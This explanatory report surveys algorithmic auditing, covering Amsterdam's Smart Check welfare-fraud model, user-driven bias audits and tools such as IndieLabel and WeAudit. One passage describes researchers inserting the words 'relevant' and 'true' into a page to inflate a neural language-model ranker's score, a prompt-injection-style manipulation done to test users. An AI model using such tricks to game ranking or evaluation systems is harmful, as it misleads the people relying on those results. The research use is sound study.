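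An investigation can be distressing. Officials can ask for bank statements, summon applicants to meetings and visit their homes without notice, and payments may arrive late. The city finds nothing wrong in more than half of these investigations. Officials hoped that Smart Check would flag fewer people than caseworkers did and be right more often. It used 15 pieces of information about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefit claims, and left out gender, nationality and age. The developers also chose a type of model that lets people trace its predictions to particular pieces of information.

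The city had to choose a measure of fairness. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the technical account by one of the reporting partners, gives figures for the original model under four measures:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants in the group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
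| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was harder on non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures, but harder on Dutch applicants by the last, which is 100% minus precision. The COMPAS dispute involved the same kind of conflict between measures, which here arose within a single project.

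The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It rejected the measure based on precision as too concerned with efficiency. The choice was defensible and took applicants' interests seriously, but the chosen measure understated the gap for people who had done nothing wrong. By that measure, non-Dutch applicants were 1.3 times as likely as Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged. Among people who needed no investigation (the third row of the table), they were 1.7 times as likely.

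In its first tests, the city found that the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city then tested its caseworkers for bias too, which is unusual. They made the opposite mistakes, wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often.

The developers corrected the model by *reweighting* its training data, which came from about 3,400 past investigations. Among applications that had needed investigation, they gave more weight to those from people with Western nationalities and less to the others. They did the reverse for applications that had not needed it, which weakened the link in the data between a foreign background and needing investigation. When they tested the model again, most of the gap in wrongful flags had disappeared, but the gap in precision had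 grown. A gap between parents and other applicants, which the city had not checked, had also grown.

### The Participation Council's objections

While developing Smart Check, the city consulted its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, all of whom approved. It also consulted the Participation Council, a group of 15 people that included benefit recipients and their advocates. Officials first presented the plan to the council in the autumn of 2021. After its members objected, the city reduced the number of variables, dropping some that could cause bias, including age.

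In March 2022, the council's members wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". They called it disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city ran its first bias tests on the model in May, so the council cannot have been reacting to the results.

The 3% figure matters because even a fairly accurate program makes many mistakes when it searches for something rare. Suppose 30 of every 1,000 applicants commit fraud, and a program catches 21 of them but wrongly flags a tenth of the honest applicants. It will flag 97 honest people, more than four for each fraudulent applicant it catches.

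The city had a partial answer, since Smart Check was meant to flag any application that needed a closer look, including those with honest mistakes, which are more common than fraud. But this raises another objection, because someone who filled in a form incorrectly could face an official with the power to visit their home.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the whole council would ever have supported the project, and thought there was "too much emotion in that group". He may have been right that better results would not have persuaded them, but that doesn't make their objection irrational. A person can accept that a program is accurate and still think the city should not use it to decide whom to suspect. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, questioned whether it was legitimate to use past data to judge people's future behaviour. He also warned that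 correcting the model for nationality would not guarantee fair treatment for smaller groups, such as migrant women.

The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* summarises a study of benefit recipients' views on AI in welfare decisions. Offering recipients a hypothetical right of appeal increased their trust only slightly and did not change their basic rejection of using AI for these decisions. An auditor who recommends an appeals process may therefore be solving a problem that recipients consider secondary.

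Amsterdam's own descriptions of the consultation leave out the disagreement. A page by Open Research Amsterdam lists Smart Check as an example of citizen participation and credits the council with "valuable input on the design and use" of the algorithm. The city did adopt some of the council's suggestions, but the page does not mention that the council had asked the city to stop.

### The pilot and its end

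The city then ran Smart Check on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023. The bias came back in the opposite direction. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than non-Dutch applicants, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at finding applications that needed investigation.

Lighthouse Reports suggests that the model flagged so many people because its training data contained an unusually high share of suspicious cases and the city probably set the cut-off too low. More than half of the past cases in the data had needed investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. Raising the cut-off would have reduced the number of flags, but Lighthouse Reports found the reversal of the bias harder to explain.

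The reporters could check much of this because the city gave them the model and its code. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so Lighthouse Reports sent its tests to city officials, who ran them and returned the totals. In *The Limits of Ethical AI*, Lighthouse Reports says it knows of no earlier arrangement like this. The reporters had to trust the city's figures, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its earlier results.

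In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said it would have been very difficult to justify continuing with a biased algorithm. The project had cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. De Koning and others had wanted perhaps another 12 months to improve the model.

*Researchworthiness*, the city's official entry for Smart Check in the Dutch Algorithm Register, lists the program as out of use. But as of its last update in September 2025, the entry still gave the result from before the pilot, that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. It did not mention the test that the program failed.

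Stopping the pilot meant returning to caseworkers, whom the city had also found to be biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, was uneasy about this, and Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff. If the only choice is between the model and the caseworkers, the caseworkers' bias is a strong argument for trying to improve the model, since being familiar doesn't make that bias less harmful.

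Anke van der Vliet, a long-standing member of the Participation Council, did not accept that these were the only options. She agreed that the existing process discriminated, and said the council had always maintained this. She and other advocates wanted the city to deal with the rising cost of living, the constant paperwork and officials' distrust of recipients. De Zwart suggested building an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. The city's bias tests could show whether the model or the caseworkers treated applicants more equally, but the council wanted to discuss whether either should be looking for suspects at all.

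The city later abolished the council through the Gemeente Amsterdam's *Intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2024). This was proposed on December 12, 2023, about two weeks after the pilot ended, but there is no evidence that the two were connected. A later advisory council has up to twelve seats, and the Gemeente Amsterdam's *Wijzigingsbesluit verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025) reserves at least six of them for clients or representatives of client organisations.

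### What more data could settle

Better data could resolve several of the arguments about COMPAS. In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, Barenstein (2019) found an important error in how ProPublica had assembled its two-year datasets, which anyone with the records can check and correct. Northpointe objected that one of ProPublica's analyses included people with less than two years of follow-up. ProPublica replied in its *Technical Response to Northpointe* that the method used in that analysis takes time into account, which a statistician can verify. Some critics thought ProPublica's cut-off for a flag was too low, but Chouldechova showed that a large gap in error rates remained at a higher cut-off.

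Finding out how far arrests reflect crimes would be harder, because court records contain only the cases that police pursued. Surveys in which people report their own offences might help. If researchers found that the true base rates were equal, much of the conflict between precision and error rates would disappear. If the rates still differed, a court would have to decide which inequality it preferred, and adding more defendants to the dataset would not help.

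Twitter's disagreement with its users over race was partly about sample size, and the larger study did much to settle it. Researchers could learn more by testing photographs that users post, or by asking women how they see a picture cropped to the body, which would show how many find it demeaning. Twitter would still have to decide how many complaints justified giving up a convenient feature, and whether people should control their own pictures even if nobody complained.

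In Amsterdam, a longer pilot might have shown whether the reversal of the bias was real. Suppose the city had scored 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, a relative difference of 22%. A gap at least that large would appear by chance about one time in six even if the model treated men and women equally. So De Koning had a reasonable case for collecting more data before giving up on the model.

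But the city could collect that data only by using the model on people who needed welfare. Hilde Weerts, a researcher interviewed in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, points out that discrimination can really be established only after it has happened. Another 12 months of testing would have led to more needless investigations, and the council had objected to the experiment itself.

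## What users notice that experts miss, and what users miss

Twitter's users spotted a possible bias in its photo cropping that the company's own test had missed, and Amsterdam's Participation Council objected to Smart Check on grounds that no bias test could settle. Such cases seem to support three arguments researchers make for involving users in audits: users know things about their own lives and communities that experts don't, people who have to live with a system's results are entitled to help decide what counts as acceptable, and thousands of users will try a system in more situations than a small team can.

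Studies can test whether users know more than experts or examine more of a system's behavior. The claim that users are entitled to take part in audits is a moral one, and it would hold even if experts found every fault first.

### What local knowledge adds

*Whose Knowledge Counts?* reproduces ChatGPT's answer about Captain James Cook and Hawai'i. According to the answer, Cook was welcome at first, tensions grew, and the visit "ended tragically" with his death in 1779. The answer omits that Cook had tried to kidnap the ruling chief of the island of Hawai'i, and that his crew brought diseases that killed thousands of Native Hawaiians. An auditor who checked the answer sentence by sentence might find no error and miss these omissions.

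In one project, researchers ran four workshops with 22 public school educators on the island of O'ahu. Public schools in Hawai'i have to teach Hawaiian language and culture, and they are adopting AI quickly. The educators designed tools that would let them see the sources of an AI's answer, tell whether the answer reflected Western or Native Hawaiian experience, and flag problems. Because genealogy is central to Hawaiian cultural practice, they wanted to trace the genealogy of a source, and an ordinary list of citations would not have satisfied them.

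Teaching in Hawai'i doesn't guarantee this kind of knowledge. The state is one of the most multicultural in the US, and the researchers point out that auditing tools have to suit people with different cultural backgrounds and levels of familiarity with AI. The workshops were about designing tools, so they were a good way to learn what educators worry about, but they didn't measure how many errors educators would catch.

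*Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) describes a team that spent many months looking for gender and racial bias in an image-captioning program. After release, the team learned that the program labelled mosques and synagogues as churches. Engineers could have tested for this easily if anyone had thought of it.

A more varied team at the company might well have caught the mislabelled mosques, so the argument from local knowledge supports hiring diverse auditors as much as it supports involving users. Hiring helps less when the harm comes from what people do with a product. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, for example, learned from its conversations on Twitter, and less than 24 hours after its release users had it posting racist and misogynistic messages.

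### Everyday algorithm auditing

Shen and colleagues use the term "everyday algorithm auditing" for investigations that grow out of ordinary use. These typically begin when someone notices a problem and tells others, who suggest explanations and test them. For instance, Twitter users swapped two politicians' ties in a photograph to check that the cropping program wasn't just selecting the red one. The company may then fix the problem, though some audits end before that.

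In one of the 15 cases Shen and colleagues list, a computer engineer noticed that Google Translate turned Persian condolences into English congratulations when the message was for people of certain countries, such as Lebanon. Other users tried their own examples and found the same error for several more countries. A Persian speaker writing about a disaster abroad could easily come across this error, but an audit team would have been unlikely to think of testing for it.

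Several of the cases began with experts rather than with untrained people discovering harm unprompted. The artist Trevor Paglen and the researcher Kate Crawford built the website ImageNet Roulette to expose how a model labelled photographs of people. Latanya Sweeney, a professor of government and technology, searched for her own name on Google and saw an advertisement linking it with an arrest record. She needed statistics to tell whether this was part of a pattern, so she compared the advertisements for many names and found that names associated with Black people brought up more advertisements of this kind.

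Shen and colleagues started from prominent cases they already knew, then searched the news and social media for more. This is a reasonable way to learn how users investigate a system, but it can't show how often they succeed, because it was likely to miss false alarms that were quickly dropped and harms that nobody noticed.

### How people look for bias

In *Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing* (2022), DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues studied 23 people. Each participant first searched Google Images while thinking aloud. They then kept a diary for 14 days, recording possible harms on any platform, and some met in small groups to discuss the reports.

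Participants' own lives shaped where they looked and what they noticed. A plus-size participant noticed how little body size varied in pictures of a "group of people". A participant from India thought the results for "wedding" were wrong for India. The researchers had chosen that search partly because it showed few same-sex couples. Many participants noticed other problems, such as the lack of disabled people, so users did add to the experts' list, at least in this small study.

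Participants submitted 160 diary reports, 74 from everyday use and 86 from deliberate searching. In 77 of them, the participant described something both algorithmic and harmful. These are counts of suspicions, and the study's design encouraged people to report them. The researchers paid participants $5 for each report, up to $30, and asked them to include cases they were unsure about.

Participants sometimes drew opposite conclusions from the same search. One looked at the results for "beautiful woman" and concluded that every race was there, while another saw nobody with a different skin tone. Google may have shown them different pictures, but they also reasoned differently. Some took one or two pictures of a minority as evidence of diversity, and others as evidence that the minority was underrepresented.

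DeVos and colleagues also saw signs of confirmation bias. Some participants searched for a term because they expected a biased result, then concluded that they had been right despite finding little or no evidence of bias. Seven participants instead assumed that search results reflected reality and used them to learn about the world. One saw many women and few men in a set of results and guessed that the field must be mostly female. Someone who reasons this way cannot find a bias in the results, because they take the results themselves as evidence that the results are accurate.

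Participants caught some weak reports by discussing them in groups. In one group, a participant wondered whether a supposed search result was really an advertisement. Another group, looking at YouTube recommendations that favoured male game developers, asked about the viewer's age, gender and search history. These were the right questions, but the reports didn't contain the answers.

### A say in the standard

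*All Eyes on the Ranker* (Rezk, Di Campli San Vito et al., 2026) defines participatory auditing as evaluating a system by the standards of the people who experience its impacts, rather than those of experts. Under this definition, some of the disagreement among the Google Images participants looks less like error. One thought that if all firefighters were white men, the pictures should show white men. Others wanted more variety than exists in the real world. Neither view is a factual mistake, and knowing how image search works doesn't qualify an engineer to choose between them.

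Affected people can have conflicting interests. A restaurant owner wants a review site to display every good review, while diners want it to hide the fake ones. If only owners helped set the standard, diners might get a worse site. End users can't always speak for decision subjects either. For example, public employees use child welfare software, but as DeVos and colleagues point out, its effects fall on families.

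*Queering the Audits* (Pranav, Valentine and colleagues, 2026) shows what affected people may ask when they are free to question the standard. Sixteen queer people at an AI conference split into four groups, each examining a different kind of system. On a worksheet, they sorted possible harms by what a system produces, what behaviour it encourages, which relationships it creates or cuts off, and what terms it imposes.

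One group considered a program that removes sexually explicit images from social media. They asked who had defined "sexually explicit" and whose norms the definition reflected. An auditor who measured how accurately the program applied the company's definition would not have asked this. Another group examined a therapy chatbot for queer youth and found many risks, but acknowledged that the chatbot might still do more good than harm for people who could not safely see a therapist.

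The groups had only 30 minutes for their analysis and considered types of system rather than particular products, so their work was closer to the harms discovery stage than to a complete audit. All four groups traced harms to how developers had defined the problem and collected data, but the worksheet had asked about those stages. The participants also had technical backgrounds in AI, so it is hard to tell what they knew from personal experience and what they knew from their work.

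Pranav and colleagues did not run a technical audit for comparison, and they acknowledge that they cannot show their method finds harms such audits miss. The harms their participants found were consistent with earlier research, which makes the findings more credible but also means that a well-read expert might have identified many of them.

### How crowds divide the work

Thousands of people examining a system should try more situations than a small team would. To find out what such crowds do, Li, Kingsley and colleagues (2023) analysed 17,984 tweets in *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits*. Two of their four cases were Twitter's cropping program and ImageNet Roulette. The others were Portrait AI, an app that redraws photographs in the style of European paintings and often made people of colour look white, and Apple Card, a credit card that many customers said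 gave women lower limits than their husbands.

| What the tweet contributed | Twitter cropping | ImageNet Roulette | Portrait AI | Apple Card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An explanation, or an idea for a test | 6% | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% |
| Evidence, such as a test image or personal experience | 10% | 52% | 73% | 4% |
| News, links or invitations to others | 5% | 31% | 18% | 85% |
| Social or technical context | 8% | 3% | 1% | 11% |
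| An emotional reaction | 69% | 13% | 8% | under 1% |

Li and colleagues labelled 1,800 tweets by hand and trained a program to label the rest. The program was 88% accurate, so the smallest percentages are rough estimates.

Counting participants greatly overstates how much testing took place. The cropping case involved 10,160 people, but 94% of them posted only once, and only about 1,100 tweets offered evidence. Many people also tested photos of the same two politicians, which made the results easier to compare but didn't extend the audit to new situations. The discussion was spread over 883 conversations, so people could easily duplicate one another's work without realising it. A much higher share of the Portrait AI posts offered evidence, partly because people were posting their portraits without trying to audit anything.

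Seven of the ten most prolific posters in the cropping case were experts with a research or technical background, as were six of the ten in the ImageNet Roulette case. The posts with the most likes and retweets came mainly from people with large followings.

Li and colleagues defend the short, angry posts that critics might dismiss as "slacktivism", arguing that the posts drew the attention of journalists, companies and regulators. Twitter dropped its automatic crop, the dataset behind ImageNet Roulette lost about 600,000 images, and New York's financial regulator investigated Apple Card. Portrait AI had the highest share of evidence but little press coverage. Its developer apologized and promised to fix the problem, but had not done so when Li and colleagues wrote.

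Four prominent cases can't prove that publicity made the difference, but it plausibly did. Publicity can prompt an organisation to investigate properly, which is valuable even when the crowd has done little testing. The cases give much less support to the idea that a large crowd will automatically examine a wide range of situations.

### A manipulated search result

Rezk and colleagues gave users a fault to find. In late 2025, they held three workshops with a total of 21 people recruited on a university campus. The participants searched a copy of English-language Wikipedia using two programs that rank pages.

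The simpler program, BM25, ranks pages mainly by how often the query's words appear in them and how rare those words are elsewhere. The other, MonoT5, is a neural language model that reorders BM25's top 100 pages by how well their meaning fits the query. The researchers compared the two using NDCG, a score that is higher when relevant pages are nearer the top and has a maximum of 1. For the query "famous doctor", BM25 scored 0.09 and MonoT5 scored 1.

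Every participant tried BM25 first and then MonoT5. Next they used a version of the site that let them switch between the programs, filter the results and see more information about each page. In the last task, they searched for "Tylenol", a brand of painkiller, and saw MonoT5's top five results.

One of these was a biography of Helen Keaney, which normally ranked 17th. The researchers had added the words "relevant", "true" and "Tylenol" to its title and snippet. MonoT5 scores a page by completing a short prompt that asks whether the page is relevant, with "true" or "false" as the answer, so adding "relevant" and "true" to the page can raise its score.

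Participants at first accepted the ranking as genuine, and became suspicious only after the workshop leaders had prompted them several times to look closely at individual results. One then noticed that the snippet mentioned Tylenol twice in the same list of brands. Rezk and colleagues conclude that participants had come to trust MonoT5 during the earlier tasks and so had become less critical.

This is plausible, but the workshops could not confirm it. The manipulated result always came in the final task, when people may have been tired, and every group had already seen MonoT5 perform well. The biography's snippet also listed brands in advertisements, so a connection with Tylenol was believable. No experts took the same test, and they might have missed the manipulation too.

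The participants noticed that most of the famous doctors in MonoT5's results were European men. The perfect NDCG score did not reflect this, because NDCG measures only relevance. However, the workshop leaders had begun by showing them a similar problem, a search for "chemist" whose results lacked gender and ethnic diversity. The participants missed another problem that nobody had mentioned.

Users are probably better at spotting errors in subjects they know. A teacher familiar with Hawaiian history can recognise what is missing from a fluent answer about Captain Cook. Few people know how a program ought to rank pages about Tylenol, so they have little to check a convincing list against. The participants also wanted to know where the pages came from and how the program ranked them. One described the site's filters as "adding tape to fix a problem that occurred much earlier".

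### Harms that one person cannot see

Shen and colleagues distinguish between harms that a single example can establish and harms that require a comparison. The programmer who found that Google Photos had labelled his Black friends as gorillas didn't need to show how often this happened, because it should never happen. Sweeney's single advertisement could have been a coincidence, so she needed a comparison to establish harm.

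On the hotel site Booking.com, guests who gave a hotel the lowest mark in every category expected a total of 0 or 1 out of 10, but the site calculated 2.5. Any guest could check this with a few clicks and repeat the test with different marks. The complaint attracted little publicity, though the company later lowered the minimum score to 1.

Many small-business owners said that the review site Yelp's filter began to hide their good reviews after they refused to buy advertising. Their complaints led to almost 700 lawsuits and wide publicity, but nobody proved that the filter was biased, and the lawsuits failed.

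An invented example shows why the owners' stories could not settle the matter. Suppose 10,000 businesses refuse an offer to advertise, and every month the filter hides a good review at 5% of all businesses, whether they advertise or not. About 500 owners will then lose a good review within a month of refusing, and if even 50 of them describe this on a forum, it will look like punishment. An individual owner can't see how often this happens in either group, so someone has to compare the businesses that refused with those that advertised. If 5% of the advertisers also lost a good review, as in this example, refusing made no difference, but if only 1% had, the owners would have a strong case.

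The Apple Card complaints had the same weakness. David Heinemeier Hansson, a well-known programmer, reported that his credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. Other couples described similar gaps, but couples with equal limits had little reason to post. According to Li and colleagues, the regulator found no illegal discrimination against women. Liz O'Sullivan rejected that conclusion in TechCrunch, arguing that the regulator's methods fell far short of current auditing standards. More stories from customers would not resolve that dispute, because it is about how the regulator compared applicants.

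Users can also miss a small bias. If a program favours one group in 54% of cases, someone who tries ten pictures will probably not notice. Other harms are invisible to the people they affect, such as when a platform never shows someone a job advertisement. DeVos and colleagues add that gig workers often can't tell how the algorithm that manages them works, and that some people don't know a system has affected them.

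### What a fair comparison would need

To find out whether users notice what experts miss, a researcher would have to give both groups the same system, access and total hours. Otherwise, 20 users might do better than three experts just because there were more of them. The users should also come from the population the system affects. Including experts from both inside and outside that population would help separate the effect of personal experience from that of technical training.

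Researchers could count what each group missed if they planted some faults in advance, as Rezk and colleagues did. But if experts planted all of them, the test would favour the kinds of harm that experts already think about, so affected people should plant some too. The order of the tasks should vary, and some participants should encounter a planted fault before they come to trust the system.

The groups would also report problems that nobody had planted, and judges who do not know who made each report should decide whether those problems are real. The judges should include both experts and affected people, with separate verdicts from each, because a panel of experts might dismiss harms that only affected people recognise. False alarms would have to count against a group, since otherwise it could get the best score by reporting everything.

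Even then, the group that found fewer faults could be the more useful one to add to an audit. Suppose a system has 20 planted faults. A team of experts finds 12 and a group of users finds ten, six of which the experts also found, so together they find 16. If a second team of experts, hired for the same money, also found 12 faults but shared ten of them with the first team, the total would be only 14. The users would then be the better addition, unless checking their false alarms cost more than the extra faults were worth.

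## Tools and procedures for audits carried out by users

Users who notice a problem often have trouble turning it into evidence. A business owner whose good reviews disappear can't see what happened to other businesses, and a developer can do little with a complaint about one search result. Researchers have built tools that do some of this work, for example by predicting a user's opinion of thousands of comments or drafting a report. But a tool that does too much can replace the user's judgement, which the audit was supposed to collect.

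### From developer-led to user-led

In the most developer-led user audits, a company invites people to try its product and sets their tasks. Practitioners interviewed for *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* had done this in individual sessions, focus groups and large crowdsourcing projects. They hoped users would notice what their own teams had overlooked, and wanted evidence to help them argue for fairness work inside the company. They found it hard to guide users without biasing them. Users may not know where to start without guidance, but showing them an example of a biased result may lead them to look only for similar ones.

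Public red-teaming events and bounties are short contests open to many people. In red-teaming, testers try to make a system misbehave. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) describes an event at the hacker conference DEF CON where more than 2,000 hackers, students and researchers tested chatbots from Meta, Google, OpenAI and other companies. Twitter's week-long bias bounty was a smaller contest of this kind. Such contests are good for finding failures that someone can demonstrate quickly, but less suitable for finding harms that build up over months.

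In user-led audits, people affected by a system help decide which system to examine. Eticas Foundation's *Community-led AI Audits* describes a method in which community members might report a hiring program that seems to discriminate, or a credit score that leads to unfair loan rejections. Auditors then work with them to understand how the system operates and whom it affects. Everyday auditing is even more user-led, because nobody organises it.

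The four tools described below fall between these ends:

| Method | Who chooses the system | What users decide |
|---|---|---|
| Company user studies | The company | How to respond to the company's tasks |
| Twitter's bounty | The company | Which harm to look for and how to demonstrate it |
| Human-Agent Audit Collaboration | The researchers, in its first test | Which products and types of failure to test |
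| PHAWM workbench | The organisation that starts the audit | Which effects matter, how to measure them and what counts as a pass |
| WeAudit | The people who set up the tool | What to try and what to report |
| IndieLabel | The people who set up the tool | Which topics to examine and what counts as toxic |
| Community-led audits | Community members, with auditors | Which system needs an audit, and part of the investigation |
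| Everyday auditing | Users | Everything, within the access they have |

A method can be only partly user-led. In IndieLabel, for example, users set the standard themselves, but they can apply it only to a program that someone else has loaded into the tool.

The Eticas Foundation criticises end-user audits and bounties for shifting most of the work onto individuals, who may lack the technical knowledge to build a case. It adds that people with little digital access, who are often vulnerable in other ways, may be unable to take part. Better software could help with the first problem but would do little for the second, because people still need time and a computer to use it.

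### IndieLabel: projecting one person's opinion

*End-User Audits* (Lam, Gordon and colleagues, 2022) introduced IndieLabel, a web tool for auditing Perspective API, a program that scores online comments for toxicity. In 2022, publishers including *The New York Times* and *El País* were using Perspective API to send comments to a human moderator, label them or reject them automatically.

To show a pattern in the program's scores, a user would normally have to rate thousands of comments and compare those ratings with the scores. IndieLabel reduces the number to about 20. Stanford HAI's *A DIY Approach to Algorithmic Audits* (2022) explains the procedure. The user rates each comment on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". The sample covers the whole scale but includes extra comments near the line between toxic and nontoxic, where a small difference of opinion changes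 the verdict. The software then trains a model in about 30 seconds to predict how the user would rate the rest of the dataset.

The user next picks a topic from a menu or types words to define one. A chart shows the comments on that topic and where Perspective API's scores differ from the ratings predicted for the user. The user reads individual comments, selects some as evidence and writes notes explaining what Perspective API got wrong. An audit of several topics takes about half an hour and ends in a report for the developer.

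The predictions come from *collaborative filtering*, a technique online shops use for recommendations. It assumes that people who have agreed before will probably agree again. IndieLabel applies it to the ratings people gave to comments in Perspective API's training data. The tool needs each person's separate ratings, because an average would hide who agreed with whom.

In this much simplified example, ratings run from 1 ("not at all toxic") to 5 ("extremely toxic"). The new user has rated three comments but not the fourth.

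| | Comment 1 | Comment 2 | Comment 3 | Comment 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Rater B | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Rater C | 4 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| New user | 1 | 5 | 2 | ? |

First, add up how far each rater is from the new user on the three comments they share. Rater A differs by 1 point in total, B by 3 and C by 7. Then give more weight to the raters who are closer:

weight = 1 ÷ (1 + total difference)

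The weights are 0.5 for A, 0.25 for B and 0.125 for C. The prediction for comment 4 is the weighted average of their ratings:

(0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.125 × 5) ÷ (0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125) ≈ 1.9

An ordinary average would have been 2.7, because it would have counted C's rating as much as A's. If the audited program gave comment 4 a score equivalent to 4, the tool would show the user a likely case of *over-flagging*, where the program treats a harmless comment as toxic. IndieLabel works on the same principle but trains a statistical model on far more ratings.

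Lam, Gordon and colleagues tested the tool with 17 people who had no technical background. They found problems that experts had already documented. Lam, Pan and colleagues write in *Anyone Can Audit! Users Can Lead Their Own Algorithmic Audits with IndieLabel* that earlier research had shown that Perspective API gave higher toxicity scores to comments that mentioned race or gender identity, or used phrases associated with African American English.

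The participants also raised problems that had received less attention. They found that the program missed veiled forms of hate and over-flagged slurs that marginalised communities have reclaimed. Some noticed that it also over-flagged discussions of sensitive subjects such as sexual assault. It is encouraging that users caught these problems, since a moderator who relied on such scores might silence the people the program was meant to protect. However, 17 people are too few to show how often users would find something new, and nobody gave experts the same tool and half hour for comparison.

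Participants sometimes disagreed. Some thought a slur for people with an intellectual disability was a problem only when used as an insult, while others did not want it used in their community at all. IndieLabel can show a developer that both views exist, but the developer still has to choose a rule.

The method's main weakness is that it can only learn from people who have supplied ratings. Suppose comment 4 contains a slur that the new user's community has reclaimed, and raters A, B and C, who are all outsiders, each gave it a 5. The prediction would be 5, whatever the user thinks. The tool would show that the user agrees with the program, and the user might never look at that comment. This problem is most likely to affect people with unusual views or from small communities, whose opinions an audit is also most likely to lack. Users can correct the model by rating more comments, and the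 participants did find reclaimed slurs that the program over-flagged. But a chart that shows no disagreement is only weak evidence that the program treats the user's community well.

A developer could also object that most of the opinions behind a report are predictions. The user can answer this by including only comments they have read. The report is also stronger if it does not count predicted disagreements as errors.

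Stanford HAI reports that Michelle Lam, who led the work, thinks a company could adapt the approach to a program that rates job applicants. That would be harder than auditing a moderation program, where a person's view of whether a comment is offensive is a reasonable standard. An applicant's view of whether 5,000 strangers are qualified is not a reasonable standard for a hiring program, and an employer would have good privacy reasons not to show applicants one another's résumés.

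Without the company's cooperation, a third party can still host an audit if it can get a suitable dataset, but it has to rely on public pressure to get anything changed. The AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, a non-profit, has released a public version of IndieLabel that lets users send reports to the alliance's database of AI flaws. The database keeps these reports permanently, but developers aren't obliged to read them.

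### WeAudit: working with other users

IndieLabel's users work alone with a program that gives each comment a score. An image generator produces no such score to disagree with, and one person can try only a few of the possible prompts. WeAudit, which Deng and colleagues designed with users and AI practitioners and published in 2025, organises people to examine image generators together.

Park and colleagues list its six activities as explore, inspect, reflect, report, discuss and verify. Suppose a user asks an image generator for "a teacher" and then "a good teacher". The user looks closely at both sets of pictures, notices that the people in the second set are younger, considers whom this might harm, and writes a report. Other users discuss whether the difference matters and run the prompts again to see whether it recurs. Users may repeat these steps several times, because a question raised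 in discussion can lead to a new prompt.

WeAudit gives newcomers worked examples and lets them see what others have tried. This helps users avoid unknowingly repeating one another's tests, as happened in earlier user audits on social media. The examples may also make users' searches more alike, since someone who has just seen an example about age will probably think of age. A related tool, MIRAGE, helps with the inspection step by displaying images from several generators side by side, so that users can tell whether a pattern is peculiar to one product.

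In a field study lasting several weeks, WeAudit's users found subtle failures that might otherwise have gone unnoticed. Practitioners said in interviews that they could act on the users' reports and were interested in using them in their regular evaluations. This suggests that users can write reports that are more useful than complaints, but the interviews don't show that the reports have changed any products.

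WeAudit delivers reports one at a time, so practitioners have to work out which ones describe the same fault. Its users also have to think up the tests themselves, and the harmful material they invent or see can be distressing. Park and colleagues designed their system partly in response to these limits.

### The PHAWM workbench

A patient whose doctor uses a program to predict hospital admissions may never see the prediction, and could not tell from one score whether the program was accurate. The Participatory Harm Auditing Workbenches and Methodologies (PHAWM) project is developing audits for people in this position. The University of Glasgow's *Research project launches free tool to make AI safer and more trustworthy* (2026) describes the free workbench that the project released in February 2026.

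An audit on the workbench starts when an organisation that uses an AI system, or is thinking of buying one, describes the system in plain language. The organisation then invites people who would use the system and people its decisions would affect. Each participant identifies possible good and bad effects, chooses a way to measure them and sets the criteria for a pass. The workbench helps participants assess the system against their criteria, and the system passes or fails separately for each of them. The organisation then collects the results and draws up a plan.

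The workbench gives participants more control over the standard than most audits do. In New York's hiring audits, applicants cannot change what the auditor measures. But the organisation still chooses the system, writes the description that participants rely on and decides whom to invite. It also decides what to do about a failure, and can use a program even if a participant fails it on every criterion.

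One of the project's test cases is Scottish Patients at Risk of Readmission and Admission (SPARRA), a program that the health service in Scotland uses to predict who will need hospital treatment in the next year. Another is the School Attachment Monitor (SAM), a prototype that analyses recordings of children aged five to nine to help specialists assess the children's bonds with their caregivers.

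Di Campli San Vito, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Artificial Intelligence is Safe and Trustworthy*, report on three workshops about SPARRA held in late 2024. They chose 12 participants aged 20 to 74 from 96 candidates, giving priority to under-represented groups. The participants named possible harms fairly easily, though not always precisely, and the researchers combined these into a list of seven. Participants rated most of the seven similarly for likelihood and impact. The harm that clearly came first was that SPARRA might give inaccurate scores to patients with poor access to resources, so that doctors diagnosed them too late.

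They found it much harder to measure this harm. One proposal was to compare the average SPARRA score of patients with poor access to resources with the average for everyone else, on the assumption that a gap would reveal a problem. An invented example shows why this would not work well:

| | Average predicted risk | Share later admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with poor access | 20% | 30% |
| Other patients | 20% | 20% |

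The program would pass because the average scores are equal, but it underestimates the risk for patients with poor access, which is the harm participants were worried about. If it had predicted 30% for these patients, it would have been right on average but would have failed. A better measure would compare predicted risk with what later happened in each group.

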